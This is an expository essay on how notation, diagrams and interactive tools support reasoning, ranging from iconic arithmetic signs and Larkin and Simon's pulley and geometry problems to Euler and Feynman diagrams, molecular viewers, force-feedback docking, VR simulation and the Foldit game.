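In *Iconicity in Mathematical Notation*, Wege, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) report what they believe is the first test of Ladd's idea. They showed 30 students invented operations such as 3 ♠ 4 and asked whether swapping the numbers would give the same result, a question with no right answer. Students said yes 66.8% of the time when the left and right halves of the sign mirrored each other, and 26.7% of the time when the same sign was turned on its side.

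In another experiment, mathematics students spent three minutes learning new signs for the four basic operations, then three minutes solving as many sums as they could. One group had diamonds for addition and multiplication and sideways triangles for subtraction and division. The other group had the reverse. The first group, whose signs matched the operations, solved 64.3 sums on average, and the second solved 52.6. Wege and colleagues attribute the difference to memory rather than visual grouping, because a sign that resembles its meaning is easier to remember. They did not check beforehand whether one group was better at arithmetic. Memory for signs also matters a lot just after people learn them, but presumably much less after twenty years of using a plus sign.

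The minus sign breaks Ladd's rule because it is symmetric and subtraction is not. Many young children treat subtraction as if the order didn't matter. For example, a child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will get 26 for 52 − 38 instead of 14. Wege and colleagues suggest that the sign's shape might contribute to this mistake, though they did not test the idea.

### Whether seeing is part of the reasoning

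Psychologists disagree about whether people use perception only to take in a problem or also to help solve it. *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning* (Landy, Allen and Zednik, 2014) uses the term *translational* for accounts in which people convert an equation into mental symbols or a mental model, solve the problem in that form, and convert the answer back into writing. In these accounts, the written notation matters only for reading the problem and recording the answer.

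Landy and colleagues propose an alternative, Perceptual Manipulations Theory, in which people solve algebra problems partly through perception. A trained person sees which terms belong together, notices when two sides have the same form, and moves symbols around on paper. Without paper, the person imagines moving the symbols, much as mental abacus users imagine moving beads. A trained person may therefore get the order of operations right without consulting a mental statement of the rule.

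This affects how much credit a notation deserves. If the translational view is right, a good notation is mainly a convenient way to get problems into the head, where the reasoning happens. If Landy and colleagues are right, the notation is part of the reasoning itself, and people would lose some of their skill without it or an imagined copy of it.

Both views predict that blurred symbols will cause mistakes. They differ over changes that leave every symbol legible. An inner system that receives only a list of symbols in order should be indifferent to spacing, and it should not confuse two rules because they look alike. A system that reasons by perceiving should be sensitive to both. Landy and colleagues collect several results that fit their prediction besides the spacing experiments:

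- Students typing logical formulas into an online tutor added spaces in patterns that matched the grouping of the formulas.
- People trained in calculus found it easier to rearrange equations when dots in the background drifted the same way as the terms they were moving.
- Spacing affected how people applied the order of operations in Python, a programming language, according to work that was then unpublished.

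These findings are strong evidence against the simplest translational account, in which the inner system receives only the identity and order of the symbols, but they don't rule out a slightly richer one. The translating stage might use spacing as a clue, so that a+b × c+d reaches the inner system as (a + b)(c + d). The inner system could then apply its rules perfectly to the wrong expression, and the student would make the errors that Landy and Goldstone observed. Landy and colleagues concede that the evidence does not completely rule out the translational view, though they think their own theory explains it more naturally.

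Landy, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *How the appearance of an operator affects its formal precedence*, used eye-tracking to test a model of arithmetic driven by visual attention. As the model predicted, multiplication signs drew people's gaze more readily than plus signs, and narrow gaps drew it about as readily as multiplication signs did. But the model could not explain all the data.

### Learning to see the structure

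Equations whose layout doesn't suggest any grouping make a better test, because any grouping must come from the viewer. In one experiment, 150 volunteers looked at expressions such as w + a × c + f with every symbol evenly spaced. After three seconds, two neighbouring letters turned red or blue, and the volunteers said whether the colours matched. The task required no algebra, but people compare colours more accurately within one object than across two, so their accuracy is a clue to which letters they see as one object.

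The researchers also set two sums that require multiplying first. After exclusions, the 78 volunteers who got both right compared colours slightly better when the letters had a multiplication sign between them. The 46 who got at least one wrong did slightly better with a plus sign. Knowing the rule seems to have changed what people saw, because the multiplication sign was the plus sign turned through 45 degrees, and its shape alone is unlikely to have made a × c look like a unit to only one group.

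The volunteers also judged whether pairs of expressions were equivalent. Among those who knew the rule, people who showed a stronger grouping effect did better at this task, and the effect accounted for nearly 10% of the variation in their scores. This link was absent among those who didn't know the rule.

The differences in colour judgements were small, and some people who were good at algebra showed the opposite pattern. The correlation also can't establish that the seeing helps with the algebra, since people who have practised more might be better at both. Landy and colleagues cite a training study that gives more direct evidence of cause, in which students who practised recognising algebraic expressions made lasting gains in reading equations and solving problems. The practice may have taught them some rules as well as training their perception, though.

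If the perceptual account is broadly right, years of algebra give a person something like a small built-in module, which picks out the parts of an expression without deliberate use of a rule. This is still far less than Yudkowsky's codic cortex, which would perceive what a program does however it was written. A trained reader of algebra sees how an expression is put together, which is not the same as seeing what it computes. For example, x(x + 2) + 1 and (x + 1)² are equal for every value of x, but most people would have to multiply them out to tell.

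### When the pattern misleads

Reading by pattern goes wrong when two rules look alike and only one is true. Students learn that aⁿ × aᵐ = aⁿ⁺ᵐ and then write aⁿ + aᵐ = aⁿ⁺ᵐ, which would make 2³ + 2³ equal 64 instead of 16. They also add fractions by adding the numerators and denominators separately, so a half plus a half becomes two quarters. In logic, beginners turn "not both X and Y" into "not X and not Y", probably because it looks like turning −(x + y) into −x − y. Landy and colleagues report that teaching the rules in a notation where the true and false versions look different can prevent some of these mistakes.

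Some algebraic rules are easier to see than others. In 2(x − y) = 2x − 2y, the right-hand side looks like a natural rearrangement of the left, whereas students have to learn x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y) as a fact. Awtry (1993), in *Visual Transformations in Symbolic Elementary Algebra*, compared these two kinds of rule in ordinary notation and in a notation that draws expressions as trees. In ordinary notation, students recognised the visually obvious rules more easily but also tended to apply them where they didn't belong. Neither difference appeared in tree notation. The quality that makes a rule easy to pick up therefore also seems to make it easy to misuse, though the evidence for misuse was weaker than for easier recognition because many scores were close to the bottom of the scale.

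Kirshner and Awtry (2004), in *Visual salience of algebraic transformations*, argue that students often respond to the patterns without engaging with the content of the rules. On this view, many persistent errors arise because students don't think about that content, though they might be quite able to understand it if they did. *Visual Flexibility in Arithmetic Expressions* calls it an open question when visual grouping helps people reason and when they rely on it too much.

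Students can also get right answers by pushing symbols without knowing why the method works. Landy and colleagues describe research on schoolchildren who solve equations by "magic motion". To solve x + 3 = 7, a child moves the 3 to the other side and makes it negative, which gives x = 7 − 3. This works because it has the same effect as subtracting 3 from both sides. A child who has learned only the movement cannot tell why 3x = 12 needs a different one, and might well write x = 12 − 3.

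Experts push symbols too. Landy and colleagues think that most symbolic reasoning works this way, and that it usually obeys the rules of mathematics because the notation is well designed and its users have trained for years. This is the saving in mental effort that Whitehead praised, and experts would be much slower without it. But an expert can also stop and check a result by another method. The child could find the mistake within seconds by putting x = 9 back into 3x = 12, which gives 27 = 12, but would have to think of trying it.

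## How diagrams reduce search and make facts visible

People write algebra in a line, so each symbol has at most two neighbours. A diagram spreads over two dimensions, so any number of lines can meet at one point, and a person who looks at that point sees them all. Larkin and Simon think much of the advantage of diagrams comes from this, and they worked through two problems in detail to show how.

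In their account, someone solving a problem has to find the facts that a rule needs (search), notice that those facts fit the rule (recognition), and apply the rule to get a new fact (inference). They compared a model that works from a list of sentences with one that works from a diagram, giving both the same facts and laws.

### The pulley problem

A weight hangs from the left end of a short rope, which runs over pulley A. The right end of the short rope helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from the left end of a long rope, which runs over pulley B, then under pulley C, and ends at the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and the second weight also hangs from pulley C. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction, and nothing moves. How many times as heavy as the first weight is the second?

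Everyone Larkin and Simon watched started by drawing a sketch. The physics is simple. A rope pulls equally hard all along its length, and the forces on anything at rest must balance. If the first weight is 1, seven inferences give the answer:

| Step | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first weight hangs from the short rope and nothing else | The left side of the short rope pulls with a force of 1 |
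| 2 | The short rope continues over pulley A | Its right side also pulls with 1 |
| 3 | Both sides of the short rope pull down on pulley A, and the long rope holds A up | The long rope pulls with 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 4 | The long rope continues over pulley B | Its middle part pulls with 2 |
| 5 | The long rope continues under pulley C | Its last part pulls with 2 |
| 6 | The middle and last parts both pull up on pulley C | C holds up 2 + 2 = 4 |
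| 7 | Pulley C and the short rope together hold up the second weight | The second weight is 4 + 1 = 5 |

The sentence model starts with 25 short statements, such as a statement that the first weight hangs from a certain rope. At each of its seven inference steps, it searches its newest results and then goes down the list until it has found everything the rule needs. It examines 138 elements in total. Steps 1 and 7 account for 56 of these because their rules apply only if no other rope holds the weight, and the model has to search the entire list to confirm that. In a drawing, a person can look at the weight and see how many ropes touch it.

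The diagram model attaches the same facts to 13 locations. When it attends to a location, it gets everything stored there and can then move to one of at most two neighbours. A wrong choice fails at once. For example, trying to calculate the pull on the long rope after step 1 fails because the pull on the right side of the short rope isn't yet known. The diagram model also needs no names for the ropes, because each rope is a single line in the drawing. The list needs labels to show that two statements are about the same rope.

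Both models make the same seven inferences, so the diagram saves work only in searching and keeping track of labels. The figure of 138 depends on a rather inefficient way of reading, and a person could underline the important sentences or make an index. Larkin and Simon also assume that moving attention to a neighbouring location takes almost no effort, which seems reasonable for three pulleys but less so for an aircraft's wiring diagram.

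### Angles and triangles that the text never names

Unlike the text of the pulley problem, the text of Larkin and Simon's geometry problem does not mention every object the solver needs. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and also cross each other between the parallels. One of the crossing lines cuts in half the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent, meaning they have the same shape and size.

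The drawing looks like an hourglass made of two triangles. The two halves of the divided line are equal, and so are the angles that face each other where the lines cross. The angles at the two ends of the divided line are equal because the outer lines are parallel. Two angles and the side between them in one triangle therefore equal those in the other, so the triangles are congruent.

The written problem doesn't mention angles, and it mentions triangles only in the statement to be proved. No one can apply the rules of geometry until they have worked out from the sentences which points, segments, angles and triangles exist. Larkin and Simon wrote a program to do this. It started with 15 statements and took 41 steps to add 78 more, all describing things anyone could see in the drawing. The rules of geometry then added 10 statements in five steps, so nearly nine-tenths of the new statements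 described what was already visible.

Larkin and Simon assumed that human vision supplies those 78 statements with essentially no effort. If so, drawing a diagram, like spacing in algebra, shifts work to the visual system, and in this case it shifts most of the work. But they had the program work out which angles matched across the parallel lines, because they doubted that everyone would see this at a glance.

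Diagrams can also make facts visible in subjects that are not spatial. In economics, a falling line shows how much of a product people will buy at each price, and a rising line shows how much producers will sell. The market price is where the lines cross. A tax of $2 on each item lifts the producers' line by $2, and the new crossing point is higher and further to the left. Without solving an equation, a student can see that the price rises by less than $2 and that people buy less.

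### How much diagrams help people

Larkin and Simon's figures come from models, so they can't establish how much a diagram helps a person. Cheng (2016), in *What Constitutes An Effective Representation?*, cites an experiment in which people solved the pulley problem, with a six-fold benefit for diagrams over sentences. This effect is large, but far smaller than the gap between 138 and almost zero. The title of Cheng's original 2004 report refers to diagrams' "benefits beyond locational indexing", so storing facts by place may not fully explain the advantage. Rewording a problem can matter even more than drawing it, since people can take sixteen times as long on one version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as on another with the same underlying structure.

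Cheng also describes diagrams that replace algebra altogether. In 1669 Christiaan Huygens and Christopher Wren presented drawings to the Royal Society that predict how two bodies bounce off each other. Suppose a body of mass 5 moves right at a speed of 2 and hits a body of mass 3 moving left at a speed of 2, and no energy is lost. If V₁ and V₂ are their velocities afterwards, the laws of momentum and energy give

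5V₁ + 3V₂ = 4

5V₁² + 3V₂² = 32

Eliminating V₂ leaves V₁² − V₁ − 2 = 0, so V₁ is either 2 or −1. The 2 is just the velocity the heavier body had before the collision. In an earlier study by Cheng, all the graduate physics students struggled to choose a method for a problem like this, and some gave a starting velocity as their answer without noticing.

A simplified version of the drawing avoids that mistake. The user marks the starting velocities, 2 and −2, on a line and finds the point between them that divides the gap in the ratio 3 to 5, with the shorter part next to the heavier body's mark. That point is 0.5. The user then moves each mark to the same distance on the other side of the point. The 2 goes to −1 and the −2 goes to 3, which are the correct final velocities. The drawing is only as accurate as the ruler, and each drawing covers one collision, while the equations cover every collision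 of this type. Cheng designs diagrams like these for teaching and clearly likes them, but accepts that equations are more general.

Diagrams can also help people solve equations. In *Diagrams benefit symbolic problem solving*, 61 seventh-graders who had studied pre-algebra for two months solved equations more accurately when the equations came with diagrams. The benefit did not depend on the student's ability or the equation's complexity.

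The results for memory are less impressive. According to the Psychonomic Society's *A picture is worth a thousand words*, Ortegren, Serra and England compared adding a diagram to a text with repeating the information, and concluded that a diagram may sometimes be worth no more than one repetition. This doesn't conflict with the pulley results, because someone trying to remember a passage has little searching for a diagram to save. But it suggests that a diagram's benefits depend on the task. Scaife and Rogers (1996) warned in *External cognition* that researchers knew little about how graphics of any kind help people think.

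### Conclusions that come free with the drawing

The logician Atsushi Shimojima gave the name *free ride* to a fact that a person would have to infer from the original statements but that appears without further work once they draw those statements. Euler circles, which stand for groups of things, give a simple example. Blake, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations*, use statements about travellers:

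- Everyone who visited Denmark visited Germany.
- No one visited both Germany and Mali.

A person can draw a circle for the people who visited each country. If everyone who visited Denmark also visited Germany, the Denmark circle goes inside the Germany circle. If no one visited both Germany and Mali, the Mali circle goes outside the Germany circle. The Mali circle must then be outside the Denmark circle too, so the diagram shows that no one visited both Denmark and Mali, although the person drew only the two premises.

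A diagram saves more work as the number of statements grows. Blake and colleagues' full example adds that everyone who visited Oman or Uganda visited Denmark, and that no one visited both Oman and Uganda. Its five statements cover five of the ten possible pairs of countries, and a correct diagram also shows how the other five pairs are related.

Blake and colleagues tested whether people benefit from diagrams by giving them 20 multiple-choice questions, each based on five such statements. Some people saw only the text, and others also saw a diagram. In a pilot, nine people with text alone got 62% right, while 14 who also had Euler circles got 94%. These groups were tiny, but adding Euler circles also improved performance significantly in the main study of 404 people. So did adding linear diagrams, which replace each circle with a horizontal line.

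Venn diagrams did not help as reliably. A Venn diagram always draws every possible overlap, which for five groups means 31 regions inside the curves, and shades the empty ones. All the facts are there, but the reader has to find them in the shading. Venn diagrams helped in a later study that compared diagrams alone with text alone. In the study that combined them with text, at least 61 of the 150 people who failed to finish were in the Venn group. Those who stayed may have been unusually good at the task, so the study's results could make Venn diagrams look better than they are.

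In *An fMRI analysis of the efficacy of Euler diagrams in logical reasoning*, Sato, Masuda and colleagues found that people solved logical problems faster with Euler diagrams and had less activity in parts of the left frontal lobe. This fits the idea that the diagram replaces some mental reasoning, though lower activity could also mean that the task was easier for some other reason.

"Free" is a slight exaggeration because, as Shimojima points out, a reader still has to recognise and interpret the new fact. The researchers also drew the diagrams before the experiments, so the results don't include the effort of turning sentences into circles or the risk of drawing them wrongly.

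### When a drawing has to show too much

A writer can say that a cup is beside a plate without saying which side it is on, but someone drawing them has to put the cup on the left or the right. Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, call this property *specificity*, meaning that graphical systems force people to represent certain kinds of information whether or not they have it. In *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), they argue that graphics are easy to process because of their specificity. A picture can leave less open, so the reader has fewer possibilities to consider.

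This becomes a problem when the premises leave something open. Suppose that everyone who visited Denmark visited Germany, and no one visited both Denmark and Mali. The Denmark circle goes inside the Germany circle as before, and the Mali circle has to stay outside the Denmark circle. But the Mali circle could lie outside the Germany circle, partly overlap it, or sit inside it. Someone who draws only the first version might conclude that no one visited both Germany and Mali, which doesn't follow.

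When a description leaves some choices open, a reasoner can draw all the possibilities and accept only what is true in every drawing. *Strategy analysis of non-consequence inference with Euler diagrams* found that more people worked this way when they could move circles of a fixed size around by hand. The method is manageable with three drawings, but ten independent choices between left and right require 1,024. A list of sentences that leaves those choices open is much shorter.

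Venn diagrams handle this case better because an unshaded region might or might not be empty, so a single diagram can leave the relation between Germany and Mali undecided. This is partly why they are harder to read, since the layout of the curves alone never shows how the sets are related.

Some mathematicians took such mistakes as proof that diagrams are unfit for rigorous argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) describes how logicians refuted this view in the 1990s by constructing diagram systems that are sound and complete. In a sound system, the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and in a complete one, they can reach every conclusion that follows from the premises. So a careful person can reason rigorously with diagrams if the system has exact rules about which features of a drawing count.

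### Feynman diagrams

To predict how particles scatter off one another, physicists using quantum theory add up a long series of terms, many of them complicated integrals. In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced a way to draw each term as a diagram of lines that meet at points. These diagrams follow exact rules.

The rules are easiest to see in a simplified theory with one kind of particle, of mass *m*, and one number *g* for how strongly the particles interact. To turn a drawing into a formula:

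1. For each point where three lines meet, write −i*g*, where i is the square root of −1.
2. Give every line a momentum, so that the total going into each point equals the total coming out.
3. For each inner line with momentum *k*, write i/(*k*² − *m*² + iε), where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the fraction from dividing by zero.
4. Multiply everything together, and integrate over every momentum that step 2 did not fix.
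5. Divide by the number of ways to swap parts of the drawing without changing it.

Suppose a particle with momentum *p* splits into two, which then rejoin. The drawing is a line with a loop in the middle. It has two meeting points and two inner lines. If one inner line carries momentum *k*, the other has to carry *p* − *k*, and nothing fixes *k*. Swapping the two inner lines leaves the drawing unchanged, so the result has to be halved:

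½ (−i*g*)² ∫ d⁴*k*/(2π)⁴ × i/(*k*² − *m*² + iε) × i/((*p* − *k*)² − *m*² + iε)

A student who knows the rules can write this integral down in a minute or so. Solving it is harder, because the integral is infinite as it stands and physicists need a separate procedure, renormalisation, to get a sensible number out of it.

The drawing also shows useful facts about the formula. The number of loops is the number of integrations, and the number of meeting points indicates roughly how much the term matters. In the theory of electrons and light, each extra pair of meeting points brings in a factor of about 1/137, so physicists can often ignore the more complicated drawings. They can also make sure no terms are missing by checking for missing drawings.

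In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Feynman recalled that a physicist named Slotnick had spent six months on one special case of a calculation, and that he himself had done the general case in an evening. This is Feynman's own account, which favours him, and his method involved more than pictures. Older methods needed a separate term for each order in which events could happen, so four events needed 24 terms, while a single Feynman diagram covers them all. That saving comes from the formula for the diagram's inner lines, which works whether or not anyone draws the diagram.

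Feynman diagrams can be too specific as well. Each line has a length and direction that mean nothing, and it looks much like a particle's track. When Feynman presented the method in 1948, Niels Bohr objected that quantum particles have no definite tracks. The number of diagrams also grows quickly with each stage of a calculation. Tatsumi Aoyama and colleagues needed 12,672 diagrams for the fifth stage alone of a calculation of the electron's magnetism published in 2012, and they used computer programs to generate and evaluate the integrals.

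### Learning to use a diagram

Larkin and Simon point out that an expert can notice things in a diagram that a beginner misses, because readers have to bring their own procedures to it. Anyone can see which squares of a chessboard are empty. A strong player also sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent's side, having learned to look for one through years of play. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest that many of those students can't yet infer anything from them. Beginners also make diagrams that don't work. The standard force diagram shows all the forces on a single object, so that everything needed for one equation is in one place. Novices often put a force in the diagram of the object that exerts it, so the equation they read off is wrong.

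The history of Feynman diagrams suggests that written instructions are often not enough to teach a notation. In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser traced how the diagrams spread after 1948. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had learned the method from Feynman in person, published step-by-step rules in 1949 that any physicist with a good library could read. Yet most early users had learned from Feynman or Dyson, or from someone who had worked with them. Many were young researchers who spent a year or two at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while Dyson was there, then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Physicists in the Soviet Union, who could read the American journals but had little personal contact with Americans, were slower to adopt the diagrams.

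People who knew Dyson were also more likely to be working on the problems the diagrams were made for, which could explain part of the pattern. The Soviet case is harder to explain this way, since Soviet physicists worked on similar problems, although the Cold War separated them from American physicists in more than one way. Kaiser also found that students tended to draw and use the diagrams in the style of their own teachers, as one would expect if they had learned mainly by watching someone and being corrected.

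## How molecular modelling software lets people see and handle molecules

Paper is flat, but molecules are three-dimensional and never stop moving. Myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, has about 1,200 atoms, not counting hydrogen. A file of its structure lists three coordinates for each atom, or about 3,600 numbers. To find which atoms are close together, a reader would have to compare about 720,000 pairs. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the list and a solid model of the protein are informationally equivalent, but a chemist can infer almost everything they want to know much faster from the model.

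### From coordinates to a shape

Programs called molecular viewers turn the list into a picture. They first work out which atoms are bonded. Two bonded carbon atoms are usually about 1.5 ångströms apart (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and carbons not bonded to each other are rarely closer than 2.4 Å. So a viewer can safely join any two carbons less than about 1.9 Å apart, and it uses other limits for other elements.

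The user then chooses a style of drawing:

| Style | What the program draws | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks | A line for each bond | How much room the atoms take up |
| Spheres | A ball for each atom, about as large as the atom | Everything behind the outermost atoms |
| Ribbon | A smooth curve through one carbon atom in each amino acid | Most of the atoms, including many that would touch a drug |
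| Surface | The skin that a rolling ball the size of a water molecule would touch | The bonds and the interior |

A ribbon drawing of myoglobin uses only about 150 of its 1,200 atoms, which is why people can take it in.

The program also has to fit three dimensions onto a flat screen. The simplest way is to ignore each atom's depth, *z*, and draw the atom at its *x* and *y*. Two atoms at (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) then appear in the same place, although they are 10 Å apart. When the user drags the mouse to turn the molecule by an angle θ about the vertical axis, the program gives every atom a new horizontal position:

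*x*′ = *x* cos θ + *z* sin θ

After a turn of 10 degrees, the front atom is at 1.85 Å and the back one at 0.12 Å, so they are 1.7 Å apart on the screen. If they had been only 5 Å apart in depth, they would have separated by half as much. Human vision turns such differences in movement into an impression of depth. The viewing software, like well-spaced algebra, presents information in a form that a built-in module can process.

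All four styles show a still molecule. They don't show how much energy it would take to bend a loop or push a drug deeper into a pocket, and they draw the doubtful parts as sharply as the certain ones. Crystallographers fit a model into a map of electron density calculated from X-ray data, and the map is often blurred. Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, point out that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these models, accepts them without peer review and that many contain errors. In one yeast protein, a reworked model moved an amino acid by 3.2 Å because the original had the chain shifted along its length. This amino acid is the same in all 1,522 related sequences they compared, so it probably matters to the protein. The original ribbon would have looked as smooth there as anywhere else. Many viewers can colour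 a structure by how uncertain each atom's position is, but the user has to think to turn this on.

### From brass models to the screen

Before computers could draw molecules, crystallographers such as John Kendrew and Max Perutz built room-sized models from wire, brass and balsa wood. O'Connor, Deeks and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling molecular conformations and dynamics in a multi-user virtual reality framework*, quote the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt on building one: "painful slow work but at the end you really know the molecule". People could walk around these models and reach into them, but the models did not show how the molecules move.

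In the 1960s, Cyrus Levinthal developed an interactive display of molecules at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Molecular Model-Building by Computer* (Levinthal, 1966) describes biochemists watching giant molecules on a screen and trying to fold them into their natural shapes. Users set the direction and speed of rotation with a globe (History of Information, *Cyrus Levinthal Builds the First System for Interactive Display of Molecular Structures*). Such equipment was still expensive in 1976, when UCSF RBVI, a molecular graphics laboratory in San Francisco, paid about $500,000 for a display and a computer to run it. People can now use molecular viewers in a web browser.

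Mulholland and Abriata (2026), in *Elements and roadmap for interactive molecular graphics and modeling “in the Holodeck”*, consider viewing molecules a largely solved problem. They think the difficulty now is handling them, because a mouse moves in two dimensions and users have to learn combinations of clicks and keys for anything else. Researchers have been trying to replace the mouse for decades, and some have measured how much the alternatives help.

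### Feeling the forces

Many drugs work by lodging in a pocket on a protein. Finding how a drug fits there is called docking, and the best fit is the position with the lowest energy. Ouh-young (1990), in *Force Display In Molecular Docking*, estimated this energy by adding up the following expression for every pair made of one drug atom and one protein atom:

332*q*₁*q*₂/(*kR*) + *A*₁*A*₂/*R*¹² − *B*₁*B*₂/*R*⁶

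Here *R* is the distance between the two atoms, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their charges, and the other letters are constants. The first term makes opposite charges attract. The second is a repulsion that matters only when the atoms nearly touch, and the third is a weak attraction. Reducing *R* by a tenth makes the repulsion about 3.5 times as large, though the movement is hardly visible on a screen. A drug with 50 atoms and a protein with 600 make 30,000 pairs, and the quality of the fit depends on every pair.

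Ouh-young let chemists feel the total force on the drug. They moved the drug on the screen with a mechanical arm, adapted from a type made for handling radioactive material at a distance. Motors in the arm pushed and twisted the user's hand in proportion to the forces on the drug. The program calculated the protein's effect at a grid of points beforehand, so it could update the forces more than 20 times a second.

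In a simple test, seven people moved an object attached to six simulated springs until the forces on it cancelled out. They took 18.9 seconds on average when they felt the forces, and 41.4 seconds when arrows on the screen showed the push and the twist instead. With the arrows, most people corrected the push and then the twist, whereas when they felt the forces, people corrected both in one continuous movement.

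Force feedback helped less with real molecules. Twelve biochemists each docked four drugs into an enzyme, two with force feedback and two without. In both conditions, the screen showed energy gauges and flashed wherever atoms collided. Moving and turning the drug as a rigid object took 573 seconds per pair of drugs with force feedback and 746 seconds without. But the biochemists also had to rotate bonds within the drugs, using dials that gave no feedback. The whole task took about 1,400 seconds with force feedback and 1,520 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

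*Project GROPE* (Brooks, Ouh-Young and colleagues, 1990) reports a roughly two-fold improvement from force feedback. CISMM's *Simulated Drug Docking* (1990), a short account from the same university, says that chemists could position the drug "up to twice as quickly". This matches the result for the springs, but with real molecules people were only 1.3 times faster, and only at positioning. Ouh-Young raised this figure to 1.77 by subtracting an estimate of thinking time and allowing for the time people had the force switched off, but a chemist docking a drug has to spend that time too. With or without force feedback, the biochemists spent about 510 seconds per pair of drugs neither moving the drug nor rotating its bonds. They tended to turn the force off when the drug was badly tangled with the protein, because so many simultaneous collisions produced an unhelpful jumble of forces.

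The docking was accurate. For one drug whose true position was known from crystallography, all twelve biochemists formed all four of the main hydrogen bonds. However, the computer signalled when they got close to the known energy, and someone working on a new drug would have no such signal. Brooks and colleagues think the most valuable result was probably that chemists said they better understood why a drug fits well or badly. No experiment tested this understanding, though it resembles what Levitt said about building models by hand. Some of the biochemists hadn't realised they were using the forces until Ouh-young cut the power to the arm and something felt wrong.

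### Reaching into a simulation

O'Connor and colleagues used virtual reality to let people handle moving molecules. The computer runs a molecular dynamics simulation, which repeatedly calculates the force on every atom and updates the atoms' positions. Each step covers one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a microsecond takes at least 500 million steps. The user wears a headset, holds a controller in each hand, and can grab an atom with either. The program adds the user's pull to the forces from the other atoms, and the simulation calculates how the molecule responds.

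They compared virtual reality with a mouse and a touchscreen on three tasks, using the same simulation software for all of them:

| Task | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a methane molecule through a carbon tube | 180 seconds | About twice as fast in virtual reality |
| Reverse the twist of a spiral molecule | 210 seconds | Similar completion rates, but a median time 30–40% shorter in virtual reality than on a touchscreen |
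| Tie a knot in a short protein chain | 180 seconds | Much easier in virtual reality, and very difficult with a mouse or touchscreen |

Thirty-two people at the University of Bristol did the first two tasks, and 32 others did the knot task at a conference on simulating biological molecules. Everyone tried all three devices, and they started on different ones to even out the effects of practice. Most had little or no experience of virtual reality.

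People did so badly at tying the knot with a mouse because a mouse can move an atom only in the plane of the screen. To move it in depth, the user has to let go, turn the view and grab it again. The simulation keeps running meanwhile, so some people who turned the view to check their loop found that it had come undone. In virtual reality, they could look at the loop from another side by moving their heads, without letting go. Virtual reality helped much less with the spiral molecule, which needed only a flat circular motion that a mouse can make well.

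Virtual reality gave people a sense of depth, freedom to walk around the molecule and the use of both hands all at once, so the experiment can't separate these benefits. People had also watched a video of the knot before trying to tie it, so the results measure how well they could carry out a known plan with their hands. In real research, working out what to do with a molecule may be the slower part.

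Deeks, Walters and colleagues came closer to real research in *Interactive molecular dynamics in virtual reality for accurate flexible protein-ligand docking* (2020). Experienced users guided drugs into the pockets of three proteins, including one from HIV, and reproduced the known positions within 5 to 10 minutes. After brief training, beginners worked at a similar speed. The answers were again known in advance, but Mulholland and Abriata describe a case where virtual reality led to a discovery. Researchers guiding small molecules through a zeolite, a porous solid used as a catalyst, found that the molecules got past a bottleneck by making a kind of three-point turn. Ordinary simulations later confirmed the movement. Mulholland worked on both virtual reality studies and so is not neutral, but he and Abriata also say that the field needs standard tests of where virtual reality helps and by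 how much.

Mulholland and Abriata also describe HandMol, a prototype that combines hand tracking with voice commands interpreted by a large language model. With such a system, a user could hold a drug in place and ask to see its hydrogen bonds without letting go to search a menu. The user would have less work translating requests into the program's terms, but would still have to know that the hydrogen bonds were worth looking at. Mulholland and Abriata think HandMol needs much more development before scientists can rely on it.

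### Players who search for a fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting this shape was a hard search problem for decades. Biochemist David Baker's laboratory had volunteers run a folding program called Rosetta on their home computers, with a screen saver that showed the search in progress. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say the computer was folding the proteins badly and they could do better. The laboratory and its collaborators then turned the search into an online game, Foldit.

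Players start with a badly folded protein and try to raise its score, which goes up as the energy calculated by Rosetta goes down. The game marks places where atoms clash, empty spaces inside the protein, and water-repelling parts that stick out when they should be buried. Players direct the search by pulling on the chain, connecting parts of it with "rubber bands" or freezing them in place, and they can run Rosetta's routines to make fine adjustments.

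In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010) gave players ten proteins whose structures were not yet public, and compared the players' best-scoring model of each with the best-scoring one from Rosetta's automatic method. The players did better on five proteins and about equally well on three. On the other two, Rosetta's model was closer but still basically wrong.

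In one puzzle, two neighbouring strands had to swap places. The starting model was 4.3 Å from the true structure on average. The players' best-scoring model was 1.4 Å away, and Rosetta's was 4.5 Å away. To swap the strands, a player had to unravel part of the protein, which temporarily made its score much worse. Rosetta tried some partial swaps but discarded them because their energy was too high. Players carried on because they could see where the strand needed to go.

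Only 8% of players managed the swap, so the result shows what the best of a large crowd can do, not what a typical player can do. Everyone could also use Rosetta's routines, so the experiment compares Rosetta alone with Rosetta under human guidance, and is not a contest between people and computers. Players had trouble starting from a fully stretched-out chain. They were better at repairing a partly correct model, where they could see from the visual cues what was wrong.

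Crystallographers have used a Foldit model to solve a protein's structure. X-ray experiments record how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction but not the phases of the waves, and a map of the atoms requires both. In molecular replacement, researchers estimate the missing phases from a model that is already close to the true structure. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (2011) reports that a model by Foldit players was accurate enough to solve the structure of a protein-cutting enzyme from the Mason–Pfizer monkey virus. This is stronger evidence of the model's accuracy than a game score, because a badly wrong model would not have led to a structure that fits the X-ray data.

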